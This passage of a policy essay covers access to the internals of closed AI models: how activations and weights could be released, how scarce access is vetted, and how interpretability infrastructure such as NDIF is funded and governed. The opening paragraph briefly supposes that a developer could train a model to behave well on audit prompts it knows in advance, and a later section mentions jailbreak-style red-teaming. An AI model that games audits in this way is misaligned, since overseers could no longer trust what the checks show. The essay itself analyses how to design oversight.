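The agreement would have to limit the number of prompts and layers to make it harder for anyone to reconstruct or imitate the model. Outsiders would also need to know that the activations came from the model the company sells. They cannot confirm this from the files alone, so an auditor might have to watch the run. The buyer or regulator should choose at least some of the prompts shortly before the run, because a developer that knew them long in advance could train the model to behave well on them.

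### Weights

Releasing the weights would give researchers everything else on this list, since they could compute activations and train dictionaries themselves. A public funder can reasonably require release of a model it has paid for, after checking the model for dangerous abilities. A regulator could in principle require a company to release its weights, and a buyer could negotiate for a private copy.

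But people could also remove the safeguards from a published model, and the developer could never withdraw it. Publishing a frontier model's weights would give away the main thing the company has to sell. Both problems are smaller for dictionaries or a limited set of activations, so rules for releasing those can be set before there is agreement about weights.

### Would companies do less interpretability?

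If companies had to share their interpretability results, they might produce fewer of them. The mouse study is the most direct evidence against this, because scientists kept creating new engineered mice after access became easier. However, many of these scientists worked for universities and cared about publications and grants, and DuPont kept its commercial rights. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a company would keep investing if it had to give its results away.

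The genome race gives more support to the objection. Public laboratories continued sequencing under the 24-hour rule, but taxpayers and a charity paid them to do so. Celera had investors, and might never have started without the prospect of selling its data. After it entered the race, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers linked the two. Celera's restrictions hindered research on the genes they covered, but scientists may have got the genome sooner because the company expected to be able to restrict its data.

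AI companies differ from Celera because they sell access to models, not dictionaries. They use interpretability to find faults in those models and monitor their behaviour. A company that published a dictionary would keep these benefits, while a competitor with a different model could make only limited use of the dictionary. A release rule should therefore discourage interpretability much less than it would have discouraged Celera's sequencing.

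Fear of embarrassment could deter companies from inspecting their models more than fear of lost sales does. A company that knows it must publish any signs of deception it finds in its own model has a reason not to look for them. None of these histories is a good test of this, since an unwelcome gene sequence doesn't make the laboratory that finds it look bad. Furman and Stern do note that individual scientists may prefer to limit scrutiny of their published results, at least in the short term.

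If a release rule applied only to companies that publish interpretability research, they could avoid it by not publishing, just as a drug company that never publishes a protein structure does not have to deposit it. The burden would also fall on the companies that share the most. Linking the rule to the sale of a frontier model would be fairer. Every seller would have to provide some evidence from the model's internals, so a company would gain nothing by not examining its model. The rule should leave the choice of method open, because a law that named sparse autoencoders could soon be out of date.

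Governments could also pay for release instead of requiring it. Williams suggests that a public body could have bought out Celera's rights and made its gene sequences public immediately. A government could pay a developer to train, document and release a dictionary for a particular closed model. This would cost more than a rule, but it would give the company a reason to do the work well.

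## How scarce access is divided and applicants vetted

Any number of researchers can download the same feature dictionary, but a GPU running one person's experiment can't run someone else's at the same time, so somebody has to decide who goes first. Other resources need a gatekeeper because they are sensitive. Medical records, for example, don't run out, but each new reader adds some risk of a leak. Access to a closed model's internals would be both scarce and sensitive.

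### Telescope time

The Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore receives more than 1,000 proposals a year for the Hubble telescope and accepts about a fifth of them, as Strolger and Natarajan (2019) report in *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*. Panels of astronomers rank the proposals by scientific merit. Successful teams pay nothing, and most have exclusive use of their data for six months (formerly a year), after which anyone can download it. Data from the largest projects is public immediately. Roughly half of all Hubble papers now use archived data, so many astronomers benefit from observations they did not request.

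A similar archive would be especially useful for closed models, because outsiders can't repeat an experiment once their access ends. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough GPUs can.

Reviewers used to see who had written each proposal. An internal study found that proposals led by men succeeded more often than those led by women in each of 11 consecutive rounds, Scientific American reported. In 2018, the institute therefore hid applicants' names from reviewers. Reid, in *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review*, believed no one had fully done this before. Applicants had to describe earlier research without taking credit for it. They put their qualifications in a separate document, which panels look at only after ranking the proposals, according to Physics Today's *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*.

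In the first anonymous round, 12 of 138 proposals led by women succeeded (8.7%), compared with 28 of 351 led by men (8.0%), according to figures in *Focus on the Science, Not the Scientist* (2018), an online discussion. Both rates are low partly because the round was mainly for medium and large projects. The difference between the two rates means very little, since the women's rate would also have been 8.0% with one fewer success.

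*Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (Johnson and Kirk, 2020) provides better evidence. It covered 15,545 applicants over 16 rounds, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary. Male reviewers rated women significantly lower than men when they could see names, but this difference disappeared under anonymous review. The study compares different years, so other changes may have contributed. Still, NASA found the results good enough to extend anonymous review to all its general observing programmes, as Scientific American reported in *Hubble Telescope Test Inspires Changes at NASA to Combat Gender Bias*.

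A company that opens a closed model to outsiders will want to know who they are. The Hubble procedure shows that this needn't affect how their ideas are judged, because a panel can rank the proposals first and someone else can check the applicants afterwards.

### X-ray beams

A synchrotron is a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays for many experiments at once. Crystallographers have used these X-rays to work out many of the structures in the Protein Data Bank. The Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, one of several synchrotrons that the US Department of Energy funds, hosts more than 5,000 researchers in a typical year.

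At the department's synchrotrons, researchers who intend to publish apply for beam time through peer review and pay nothing for it. A company that wants to keep its results secret pays the full cost of the time it uses.

Under this rule, facilities don't have to decide whether an applicant is commercial. Any group, whether from a company or a university, can use the beam for free if it publishes its results, but has to pay if it wants to keep them secret. The promise to publish is hard to enforce because experiments fail and papers take years, but facilities can consider a group's record when it next applies.

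NDIF could adopt the same rule for its publicly funded machines, which currently serve only education and research. Fees from companies that want private results could pay for more GPUs, as long as paying users don't push the others to the back of the queue.

### Medical records

UK Biobank keeps records of the genes, health and habits of about 500,000 volunteers in Britain. Over 22,000 scientists in 60 countries have worked with these records, contributing to more than 18,000 papers (Rocher and Morley, 2026, *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*). Staff vet the researchers and the purpose of each project. The researchers' institutions then sign a contract to keep the data secure and not to pass it on. The data doesn't include names or addresses.

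In 2024, *The Guardian* reported claims that a far-right network had obtained UK Biobank data for "race science". UK Biobank replied that it had never approved any of the people named and had found no evidence of misuse.

Leaks by approved researchers are much better documented. Some researchers accidentally posted UK Biobank data online along with their code. In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, privacy researcher Luc Rocher counted 110 takedown notices covering 197 code repositories that belonged to 170 developers. One file had hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. In a test described in Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a reporter found a volunteer's hospital records using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

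In April 2026, UK Biobank found data for sale on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. The data had come from researchers at three academic institutions, all of which had passed the vetting. Collins wrote in *A message to our participants* that Alibaba had removed the listings and that UK Biobank had been advised there were no sales. UK Biobank suspended the three institutions and closed its research platform to everyone.

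Researchers were already supposed to analyse the data on that platform, but they could still download large files. UK Biobank planned to reopen in stages from September, at first without downloads. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* (2026) promises limited manual checks of outgoing files later in the year and automatic ones by early 2027. Thousands of people who had followed the rules lost about half a year of work to the closure, and all projects got six extra months to make up for it.

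UK Biobank has accepted all nine recommendations in its Oversight Committee's June report, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). The campaign group medConfidential called the report "neither comprehensive nor forensic" in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*.

### Data from online platforms

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can ask for non-public data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator decides whether they get it. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) lists the main conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm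 to elections, or the measures that platforms take against them.

Researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform is established decides. In 2025, that was Ireland's media regulator for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). The deciding regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a data request or explain its refusal, although it can extend this deadline.

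A platform can ask the regulator to change the request. Commercial secrecy can justify a more secure form of access, such as letting researchers analyse the data on the platform's own computers, but it isn't automatically a reason to refuse. The platform can also propose mediation, which the regulator can decline.

Applications opened in late October 2025. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team applied on October 28 for TikTok data about Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused the application on February 19 because it found problems on five of seven points. Among other things, the team hadn't justified the amount of data it requested or shown that it could keep the data secure. The team's members worked full-time at two Dutch universities, but they hadn't proved they were eligible because their documents were not in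 an official language of the regulator.

Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). On September 16, Bruns reported from a conference keynote that regulators had still approved none (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, 2026). By then, the standard 80 working days had passed for all 49. On September 4, however, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). The two accounts conflict, unless AlgorithmWatch had only an application under review.

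For data that is already public on a platform, researchers apply to the company instead of a regulator. X rejected about three quarters of these applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters, Bruns notes. The Commission later fined X. Under its decision, X could not reject researchers merely because they had no institution, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. When companies decide, a researcher's chances depend heavily on the company. A regulator applies the same rules to every company, but so far almost nobody has gained access that way.

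ChatGPT will come under these rules in January 2027, because the Commission has designated it as a very large search engine. Researchers might then request activations. They would have to connect the request to a systemic risk, and OpenAI could object that the data doesn't exist, since a model's activations normally disappear once it has answered. Vermeulen and Lemoine also point out that it is unclear how far the designation covers ChatGPT's ordinary chat function. Article 40 is therefore more likely to give researchers records of how people use ChatGPT than access to the model's internals.

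### What a gatekeeper has to settle

Anyone who runs a service for inspecting models has to decide who may apply, who judges the applications and on what grounds, how long review takes, whether applicants can appeal, and who controls publication. The table compares these choices for Hubble, Article 40, NDIF and a pilot Anthropic ran in 2026.

| | Hubble | Article 40, non-public data | NDIF | Anthropic's pilot |
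|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Astronomers anywhere | Members of research organisations anywhere | People in education or research with a US link | Three groups that Anthropic chose |
| Who judges | Other astronomers | A national regulator | NDIF, with little selection | Anthropic |
| Grounds | Scientific merit | Conditions set by law | Affiliation, plus the model developer's permission | Expertise and an existing relationship |
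| Speed | Regular rounds | 80 working days, or longer | Depends on the queue | About six months from start to first results |
| Appeal | Apply again | Through the national courts | No formal route known | No formal route known |
| Publication | Up to the team; data becomes public later | Compulsory and free to read | Up to the researcher | Up to the researchers, after limited review |

NDIF can vet applicants lightly because it serves models whose weights are already public. NDIF says its outside advisory board advises on strategy and researchers' needs. A simple queue is fair enough while jobs are short. If NDIF wants to host frontier-sized models or run jobs that occupy every GPU for days, it will probably need review panels like Hubble's for the large jobs and a queue for the rest. The small European pilot already had to turn away nearly half of its applicants.

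Open-weight licences involve hardly any vetting. Meta's Llama licence, for instance, requires a separate agreement only from companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Other users accept the terms and provide some personal details before downloading. Meta can reject applicants, who have no right of appeal, but it has no say over what researchers publish.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also run programmes that give free API credit to researchers they select. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 per project, which is less than the price of renting eight of the latest GPUs for a day. The credit pays only for the models' outputs, so these programmes make black-box research cheaper but don't give researchers access to internals.

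### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use its Claude models: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The pilot did not cover model internals, but it illustrates what happens when a company controls access.

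Each group wrote questions to ask about each conversation, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted. Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group, and Anthropic's software sorted the answers into categories. The researchers saw descriptions of the categories and the number of conversations in each, but never the conversations. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

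Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the company chose groups it already knew and trusted, with expertise it lacked. The contracts let Anthropic review the groups' work for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and anything that could help people break its usage rules. Otherwise, the groups could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The company requested some corrections to descriptions of its method.

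These are fairly good terms for publication, but Anthropic also had the final say over what data the groups received. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories in each study, mainly where they described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. That may well be right, but the Oxford group couldn't check without the underlying conversations.

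To protect privacy, staff read every category before releasing it, and a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying, without success, to identify users from the results. Anthropic found the process slow and expensive, and hasn't yet decided how far it can expand the pilot.

A similar programme for activations would avoid much of this work if researchers used their own prompts, since they wouldn't see customers' conversations. Staff would instead have to check that the results didn't reveal too much about the model. The company could keep that task and let an outside panel choose the researchers from an open call, so that groups critical of the company would also have a chance. Researchers should be free to reject the company's comments on accuracy, because a company that can insist on corrections has some control over the findings.

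### Research without permission

Some researchers test closed models without asking the developer, usually by looking for prompts that get past its safeguards. This can break the company's terms of use, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked companies to make two promises:

- A legal safe harbour, under which a company would not take legal action against good-faith research that follows accepted rules for reporting flaws.
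- A technical safe harbour, under which it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work.

Someone still has to distinguish genuine researchers from people who only claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could let suspended researchers appeal to an independent reviewer. They argued that companies that choose their own testers may favour friendly ones.

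Companies have adopted only parts of this proposal. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its protection for security researchers to some research on model safety. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard promise that a company can make to people who test its AI systems in good faith. No leading developer seems to have accepted independent approval of researchers or independent appeals.

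Even the full proposal would protect only research that people can already do from the outside, since a promise not to sue doesn't provide access to a closed model's activations.

### How strict vetting should be

The best argument for strict vetting is that some mistakes are permanent. UK Biobank can suspend an institution but can't recall every copy of a file, and a company whose weights leak would have the same problem. Careless applications also take up regulators' time. Goanta and Iamnitchi say this about their own application, which failed, but they still think a heavy burden of proof suits such sensitive data.

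But vetting hasn't been good at telling safe applicants from unsafe ones. Three institutions passed UK Biobank's checks before their data appeared for sale, while full-time staff at two Dutch universities could not prove to the Irish regulator that they were eligible. Formal checks mostly measure whether an applicant has a respectable employer and good administrative support. They put independent researchers and small universities at a disadvantage, and do little to prevent accidents by well-meaning people.

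Vetting also becomes less effective as the number of users grows. If each approved person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak among *n* people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 2% for 20 people, 63% for 1,000, and practically 100% for UK Biobank's 22,000. A summary of *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) concludes that vetting institutions and researchers isn't enough.

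Gatekeepers should therefore pay more attention to what users can take away. If researchers can only send prompts to a model on the company's computers and download a limited set of activations, a quick identity check and a rule against sharing accounts may be enough for most of them. Strict vetting makes more sense for the few who need to fine-tune a closed model or collect activations in bulk. UK Biobank is making a similar change by checking outgoing files, but it started only after the data had left.

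## Who pays for upkeep and who decides

A shared service costs money for as long as people use it, but most research funding comes as grants lasting three to five years. When a grant ends, an established database has to compete with new projects, and funders mostly look for new ideas. Reiser, Berardini and colleagues (2016), who run a plant database that lost its grant, describe this problem in *Sustainable funding for biocuration*. They cite a study which found that 62.3% of 326 biological databases from a 1997 catalogue were dead 18 years later. The survivors tended to have long-term support from an institution or a government.

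Users have little reason to make up the difference. Suppose a database costs $1 million a year to run, and 1,000 laboratories each gain $2,000 a year from it. Together they gain twice what it costs, but a laboratory that doesn't pay its $1,000 share still gets the full $2,000 as long as enough others pay. Reiser and colleagues once asked companies for voluntary sponsorship and concluded that it always brings in less than a compulsory fee.

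Maintaining shared databases costs little compared with research budgets. Gabella, Durinx and Appel (2018), in *Funding knowledgebases*, calculated that about 0.1% of what five agencies spend on life science grants could cover the €20 million budget of UniProt, a large protein database. Poveda, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *The missing link in FAIR data policy*, cite an estimate that less than 1% of life science research funding would pay for core databases worldwide. Several of these researchers work at the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which helps fund UniProt, so they have a stake in these figures. Funders have not set aside such a share, and the Wellcome Trust has ended its competitive funding for databases.

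### A plant database that charges its users

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) opened in 1999. Its curators read papers about *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that biologists use as a standard test species, and record what each gene does. According to Grant's *Plant Data, for a Price*, the US science agency NSF paid for nearly all of this work, at one point providing $1.6 million a year. In 2009, TAIR's staff learned that NSF would cut the funding by 25% each year and end it in 2013. Between 40,000 and 60,000 people were using the database each month.

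NSF then helped fund Araport, a new project that combined plant data from many sources. Araport took most of its curated gene summaries from TAIR, so NSF was paying for a new portal while withdrawing support from the people who wrote much of its content.

TAIR's four remaining staff set up a nonprofit and began collecting subscriptions, first from companies and then from universities. They charged each university according to how much it used the database. Occasional users could read a few pages a month for free, the poorest countries paid nothing, and all data became free after a year. Within a year, subscriptions brought in $860,000 annually. Reiser and colleagues compared the same weeks of autumn 2013 and 2015 and found that visits had fallen by only about 2%.

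TAIR still runs this way. *Recent major changes to TAIR* lists 220 subscribing institutions, 10 consortia and 517 individuals in August 2025, although curators work through the literature more slowly than at the peak of NSF funding. According to *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024*, universities and a few national governments pay about 86% of the subscription revenue, and companies pay only about 10%. Much of the money therefore still comes from public research budgets, though it is now spread across many of them.

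Reiser and colleagues think TAIR succeeded partly because it already had many users and no real substitute. Neuronpedia, the website for browsing feature dictionaries, would find it harder to charge for its data, since its licence lets anyone copy the data and host it for free. TAIR's one-year delay would also be too long for data on AI models, which goes out of date quickly. Neuronpedia and NDIF, the service that runs experiments on large open-weight models, could more easily charge for computing time.

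### A fruit fly database with one main funder

FlyBase collects what biologists know about fruit fly genes. NIH has funded it since 1992 through a grant to Harvard University, and that grant supplied about 90% of FlyBase's money, according to The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*. The latest grant was worth more than $2 million a year and was due to run until January 2029.

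In May 2025, the government cancelled Harvard's federal grants in a dispute unrelated to FlyBase. Harvard paid FlyBase's staff for a few months, then refused to continue. All eight FlyBase employees at Harvard lost their jobs (FlyBase, 2025). The teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge also lost their share of the grant money, because they received it through Harvard.

FlyBase had started collecting voluntary fees from users a few years earlier, but had reported them as income on the same grant, so the fees were frozen too. By the autumn, the US team had raised about $150,000 in donations, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. That would have replaced less than a month of grant funding. Together with a large philanthropic gift and the money raised in England, it was enough to keep a reduced staff for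 a year.

A judge ruled in September that cancelling Harvard's funding was unconstitutional. In March 2026, FlyBase (2026) announced that the US teams had their funding back but the Cambridge team did not. The Cambridge team now asks fly laboratories for annual contributions and warns that without them the database will stop taking in new data.

FlyBase had a renewed grant, decades of support and users who relied on it daily. It was still vulnerable because one agency provided nearly all its funding through one university, and its backup income went into the same account.

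### arXiv leaves its university

Most AI research in this field first appears on arXiv, a free website where scientists post papers before journals review them. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991 and brought it to Cornell University ten years later. Foundations, research grants and voluntary membership fees from universities and libraries were supposed to cover its costs. According to Physics Today (2026), arXiv spent about $6.7 million in the 2025 financial year and ran a deficit of $297,000. Cornell's technology campus covered such deficits until the university faced funding cuts.

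On July 1, 2026, arXiv became an independent nonprofit. It has raised enough for its first three years, and the Simons Foundation has promised support for at least five. Greg Morrisett, the Cornell dean who oversaw arXiv, gave two reasons for the move besides the deficit. Some organisations in Europe and Asia were reluctant to send money to an American university and hope it reached arXiv, and universities seldom pay enough to hire good software engineers. Both reasons also apply to NDIF. Two other preprint sites, bioRxiv and medRxiv, left their parent laboratory in 2025 for similar reasons (Science, 2026).

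arXiv's users still do not control it now that it is independent. Cornell and the Simons Foundation are its two legal members for up to five years, and they appointed the first board. The board chooses later directors and oversees the chief executive, while councils of scientists and institutions advise.

### What the Protein Data Bank costs

The Protein Data Bank, the archive of molecular structures, has had steadier support. The US government has funded it without interruption since 1971, according to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*, and renewed the funding for five years in early 2024. Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* gives the five-year total as $49.4 million, or about $9.9 million a year.

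The archive's US centre, RCSB PDB, estimates that replacing the archive's contents would cost more than $23 billion. According to RCSB PDB's *Impact*, this is the number of structures multiplied by an assumed $100,000 each. On these figures, a year's funding for the US centre equals 0.04% of the replacement cost, or the cost of working out about 100 structures again.

The $23 billion figure overstates the cost of a loss, since nobody would repeat every experiment and other centres hold copies. The $9.9 million excludes spending in Europe and Asia. But even if the whole archive cost three times as much and only a tenth of the structures were worth replacing, a year's upkeep would be little more than 1% of the cost of replacing them.

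### Who pays for interpretability infrastructure

In 2024, NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for NDIF. The grant runs from May 1, 2024 to April 30, 2028, according to HigherGov's record of the award, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NSF pays in instalments and had committed $6.19 million by August 2025. NSF does not appear to have announced a successor grant, and the current one ends in less than 17 months.

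The $9 million grant averages $2.25 million a year over four years, close to the old FlyBase grant. Supercomputing centres also contribute machines. At November's spot price of about $1,300 a day, renting enough chips to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro loaded all year would cost roughly $470,000, about a fifth of the average annual grant. That figure covers only one model and excludes engineers' pay.

In 2023, Austin Chen of the funding site Manifund gave Neuronpedia's founder, Johnny Lin, $2,500 for a working website that Chen thought would have cost $10,000–20,000 to commission. Another funder gave $25,000. By February 9, 2024, this money had run out and Lin was paying the bills himself while working more than 70 hours a week, according to Neuronpedia's fundraising page.

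Lin asked for $250,000 to cover a year. About $90,000 was for taxes, $3,000–5,000 a month for servers and databases, $3,000 a month for contractors, and the rest for living costs. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety work, then made a grant of undisclosed size. Lin later closed the funding request page because the request no longer matched Neuronpedia's finances. Donors can now give through Neuronpedia's *Decode* page, which also covers SAELens, the software library for sparse autoencoders. Ashgro, a separate nonprofit, hosts the project and can receive donations for it.

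Companies pay for most of the large releases, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's tools for reading activations. The computing time alone is worth more than most grants in this field, but the companies don't promise to maintain what they release. Google DeepMind has cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, so researchers can't count on getting a set for every new Gemma model.

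| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| TAIR, subscriptions | $860,000 | One year, at the end of 2014 |
| FlyBase, NIH grant | Over $2 million | Each year until May 2025 |
| arXiv, total spending | $6.7 million | Financial year 2025 |
| Protein Data Bank, US centre | $49.4 million | Five years from 2024 |
| NDIF, NSF grant | $9 million | Four years from May 2024 |
| Neuronpedia, amount Lin requested | $250,000 | One year |
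| Goodfire, investment round | $150 million | February 2026 |

The last row is an outlier because Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $150 million in one round, almost 17 times NDIF's entire grant. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the deal valued the company at $1.25 billion and that its investors included Salesforce and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

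These investors are willing to fund interpretability, but they expect a return. Goodfire sells a platform that helps customers find faults in their models. For Prima Mente, a health company, Goodfire found that a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease relied mainly on the length of DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire has also published some of its tools and results, which it can justify to shareholders because this attracts staff and customers. Running a free service for competitors and academics year after year would be much harder to justify.

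### Six kinds of owner

Who owns a service matters most when its users and funders want different things, or when the service closes. The table covers the main arrangements now in use, plus CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which people often suggest as a model for AI.

| | Who can change the rules | Who can close it | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF, a university project | Northeastern's team, within NSF's conditions | The university, or in practice NSF | Others can reuse the code and download the models, but the running service ends |
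| Neuronpedia, a small nonprofit project | Its staff | Its staff or host, or donors who stop giving | Anyone can keep and republish a copy |
| Goodfire, a company | Managers, and ultimately shareholders | The same people | Published files survive if others have copies; the rest belongs to the company or a buyer |
| Petri, a tool given away | Meridian Labs | Meridian Labs can stop work on it | Anyone can continue from the public code |
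| Protein Data Bank, a consortium | The partners, under a shared charter | No single partner or funder | The other centres still have the archive |
| CERN, a treaty organisation | Its member states | Its member states | Computing centres in many countries hold copies |

NDIF's external board only advises, so the team at Northeastern makes the decisions. This can help a small project change quickly. The team rewrote the way NDIF handles requests within a couple of years, which a committee of users might not have approved so soon. But researchers whose work depends on NDIF can't insist that it offer a particular model or give a year's notice before closing.

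In October 2025 Anthropic launched Petri, a set of tests in which one AI model holds simulated conversations with the model under test and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has since passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, so that people in the industry and beyond will regard the results as neutral. Petri tests only what models write and do, but the same kind of handover could also work for tools that read internals.

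The transfer means Anthropic can no longer decide alone what goes into a test it uses on every new Claude model. Other developers may be more willing to use the tool now that a rival no longer controls it. But if Meridian came to rely on one developer for money or engineers, that developer could have much of an owner's influence over the tool without owning it.

The Protein Data Bank's US, European and Japanese centres are locally funded, according to *Analysis of impact metrics for the Protein Data Bank*, and all of them use the same data dictionary and the same system for checking new entries. The partners have managed the archive together since 2003. Their charter was last renewed in 2021, when the Electron Microscopy Data Bank joined, according to *Protein Data Bank*. A government that stopped paying could close its own centre and damage the service, but it couldn't take the archive away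 from everyone else.

CERN is far larger and harder to change. Twelve European countries founded it by treaty in 1954, and it now has about twice as many members. Together they pay more than a billion Swiss francs a year, each in proportion to its national income. Each country has one vote on the council. The treaty lets members dissolve CERN by agreement, and requires them to do so if fewer than five remain. CERN continues if a country leaves, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

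A treaty suits an accelerator that takes decades to plan and that no member could comfortably afford alone. NDIF costs several hundred times less per year, and its methods can change completely while a treaty is still being negotiated. Open-weight models don't need a treaty organisation. The strongest argument for one would be that several governments could jointly hold and inspect closed models that companies would not entrust to one country.

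For them, the Protein Data Bank is the better example. The small pilot in Ansbach, Germany, showed that a second institution can run NDIF's software. If a few countries each paid for one such centre and agreed on formats and a shared way to submit experiments, researchers could switch to another centre when one lost its funding. Each centre could also host only some of the largest models, so none would have to buy enough chips for all of them.

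### Planning for closure

Few services plan for their own closure. *Making genomic data FAIR through effective Data Portals* reports that an NIH institute shut down VeuPathDB, a group of databases, within a few months. It adds that no known programme, at the NIH or any other funder, offers guidelines for closing a database or a place to keep its contents. Databases that store their data as ordinary files are easier to rescue than those that depend on special servers. Neuronpedia's downloadable files are therefore fairly safe, but NDIF's main product is a running service, which cannot be archived.

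Geoffrey Bilder, Jennifer Lin and Cameron Neylon proposed a broader set of rules in 2015, the Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure. They wanted to prevent services that researchers depend on from failing or falling under the control of a company or another narrow interest. The principles have three parts:

- Governance. The research community should control the organisation, which should operate openly, not lobby for its own narrow interests, and publish a "living will" that explains how it would close or hand over its work.
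- Sustainability. Temporary grants should pay only for temporary projects. The organisation should aim for a surplus and a reserve that covers about a year of costs, and earn its income from services, not from selling data.
- Insurance. The code and data should be open, within the limits of privacy law, and the organisation should promise not to use patents to stop others from copying the service. Users can then start a new version if they lose confidence in the old one.

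NDIF and Neuronpedia do well on the last part and poorly on the other two.

| | NDIF | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Users share control | No, a board advises | No |
| Published plan for closing | None known | None known |
| Permanent work has permanent funding | No, most of it depends on a four-year grant | No, it depends on grants and donations |
| A year's costs in reserve | None known | None known |
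| Income from services | None, free to use | None known, free to use |
| Open code and data | Yes | Yes |

Neither project is to blame for all of its gaps. US rules generally stop universities from saving federal grant money in a reserve, and a project run by a handful of people has little need for elections. Following the principles can also threaten a project's survival. TAIR charges for recent data, which the principles advise against, and it might well have closed if it had followed them.

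Keeping a reserve is probably the most useful rule. If an organisation has *R* months of costs saved and loses a funder that provided a share *s* of its budget, it can continue unchanged for *R*/*s* months. An organisation that loses 90% of its income, as FlyBase did, can therefore last about 13 months on a year's reserve. If the lost funder had paid only a quarter of the budget, the same reserve would last four years. Finding several medium-sized funders therefore protects a service as much as saving does.

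Planning for a shutdown costs almost nothing. NDIF could publish a plan now that covers how much notice users would get, who would maintain the NNsight software, and which other institutions could take over the models. Neuronpedia could arrange for a university library to store a full copy of its data every few months.

### Proposals, and what governments have paid for

In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (March 2025), Bau, McGrath and colleagues asked the US government to provide sustained funding for interpretability projects such as NDIF, create a working group on standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and dedicate computing to interpretability at three federal agencies, including NSF and the Department of Energy.

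Their main argument was competition with China. Research on the internals of "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, had concentrated on China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to its own models' internals. They proposed that American companies open their models to researchers as NDIF does, without releasing the weights.

All four have a stake in the result. Bau directs NDIF, McGrath co-founded Goodfire, Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs an AI research group at MIT, and Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that audits models for companies and governments. Someone else should therefore judge whether NDIF's interface is the right one to turn into a standard. Having a stake doesn't make the proposals wrong, and few people without one know the subject well enough to write them.

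The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes research grants, prizes, tax credits, and agreements for companies, interpretability groups and agencies to look for weaknesses in models together. It also recommends that agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work, and that they count a poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. The memo notes that agencies would first need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which is difficult at present. Current benchmarks can't reliably rank even similar sparse autoencoders, so a purchasing rule based on interpretability rankings would be premature.

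Most of these tools would fund discoveries rather than upkeep, because prizes and research grants go to people who do something new. One item on the memo's list, a government commitment to be the first customer for interpretability platforms, could help with upkeep more than seems intended. A federal agency could buy an annual subscription to a service like NDIF on behalf of all US researchers, much as China and Switzerland did with TAIR. The service would then have a regular customer that expected it to keep working, and it wouldn't have to invent something new every few years to qualify for money.

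Since then, the US government has put more money into shared AI research in general. On September 1, 2026, NSF created an operations centre for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), the federal computing programme. The centre will receive $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Supercomputing centres in San Diego and Austin will use the money to run a national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computers, data and models.

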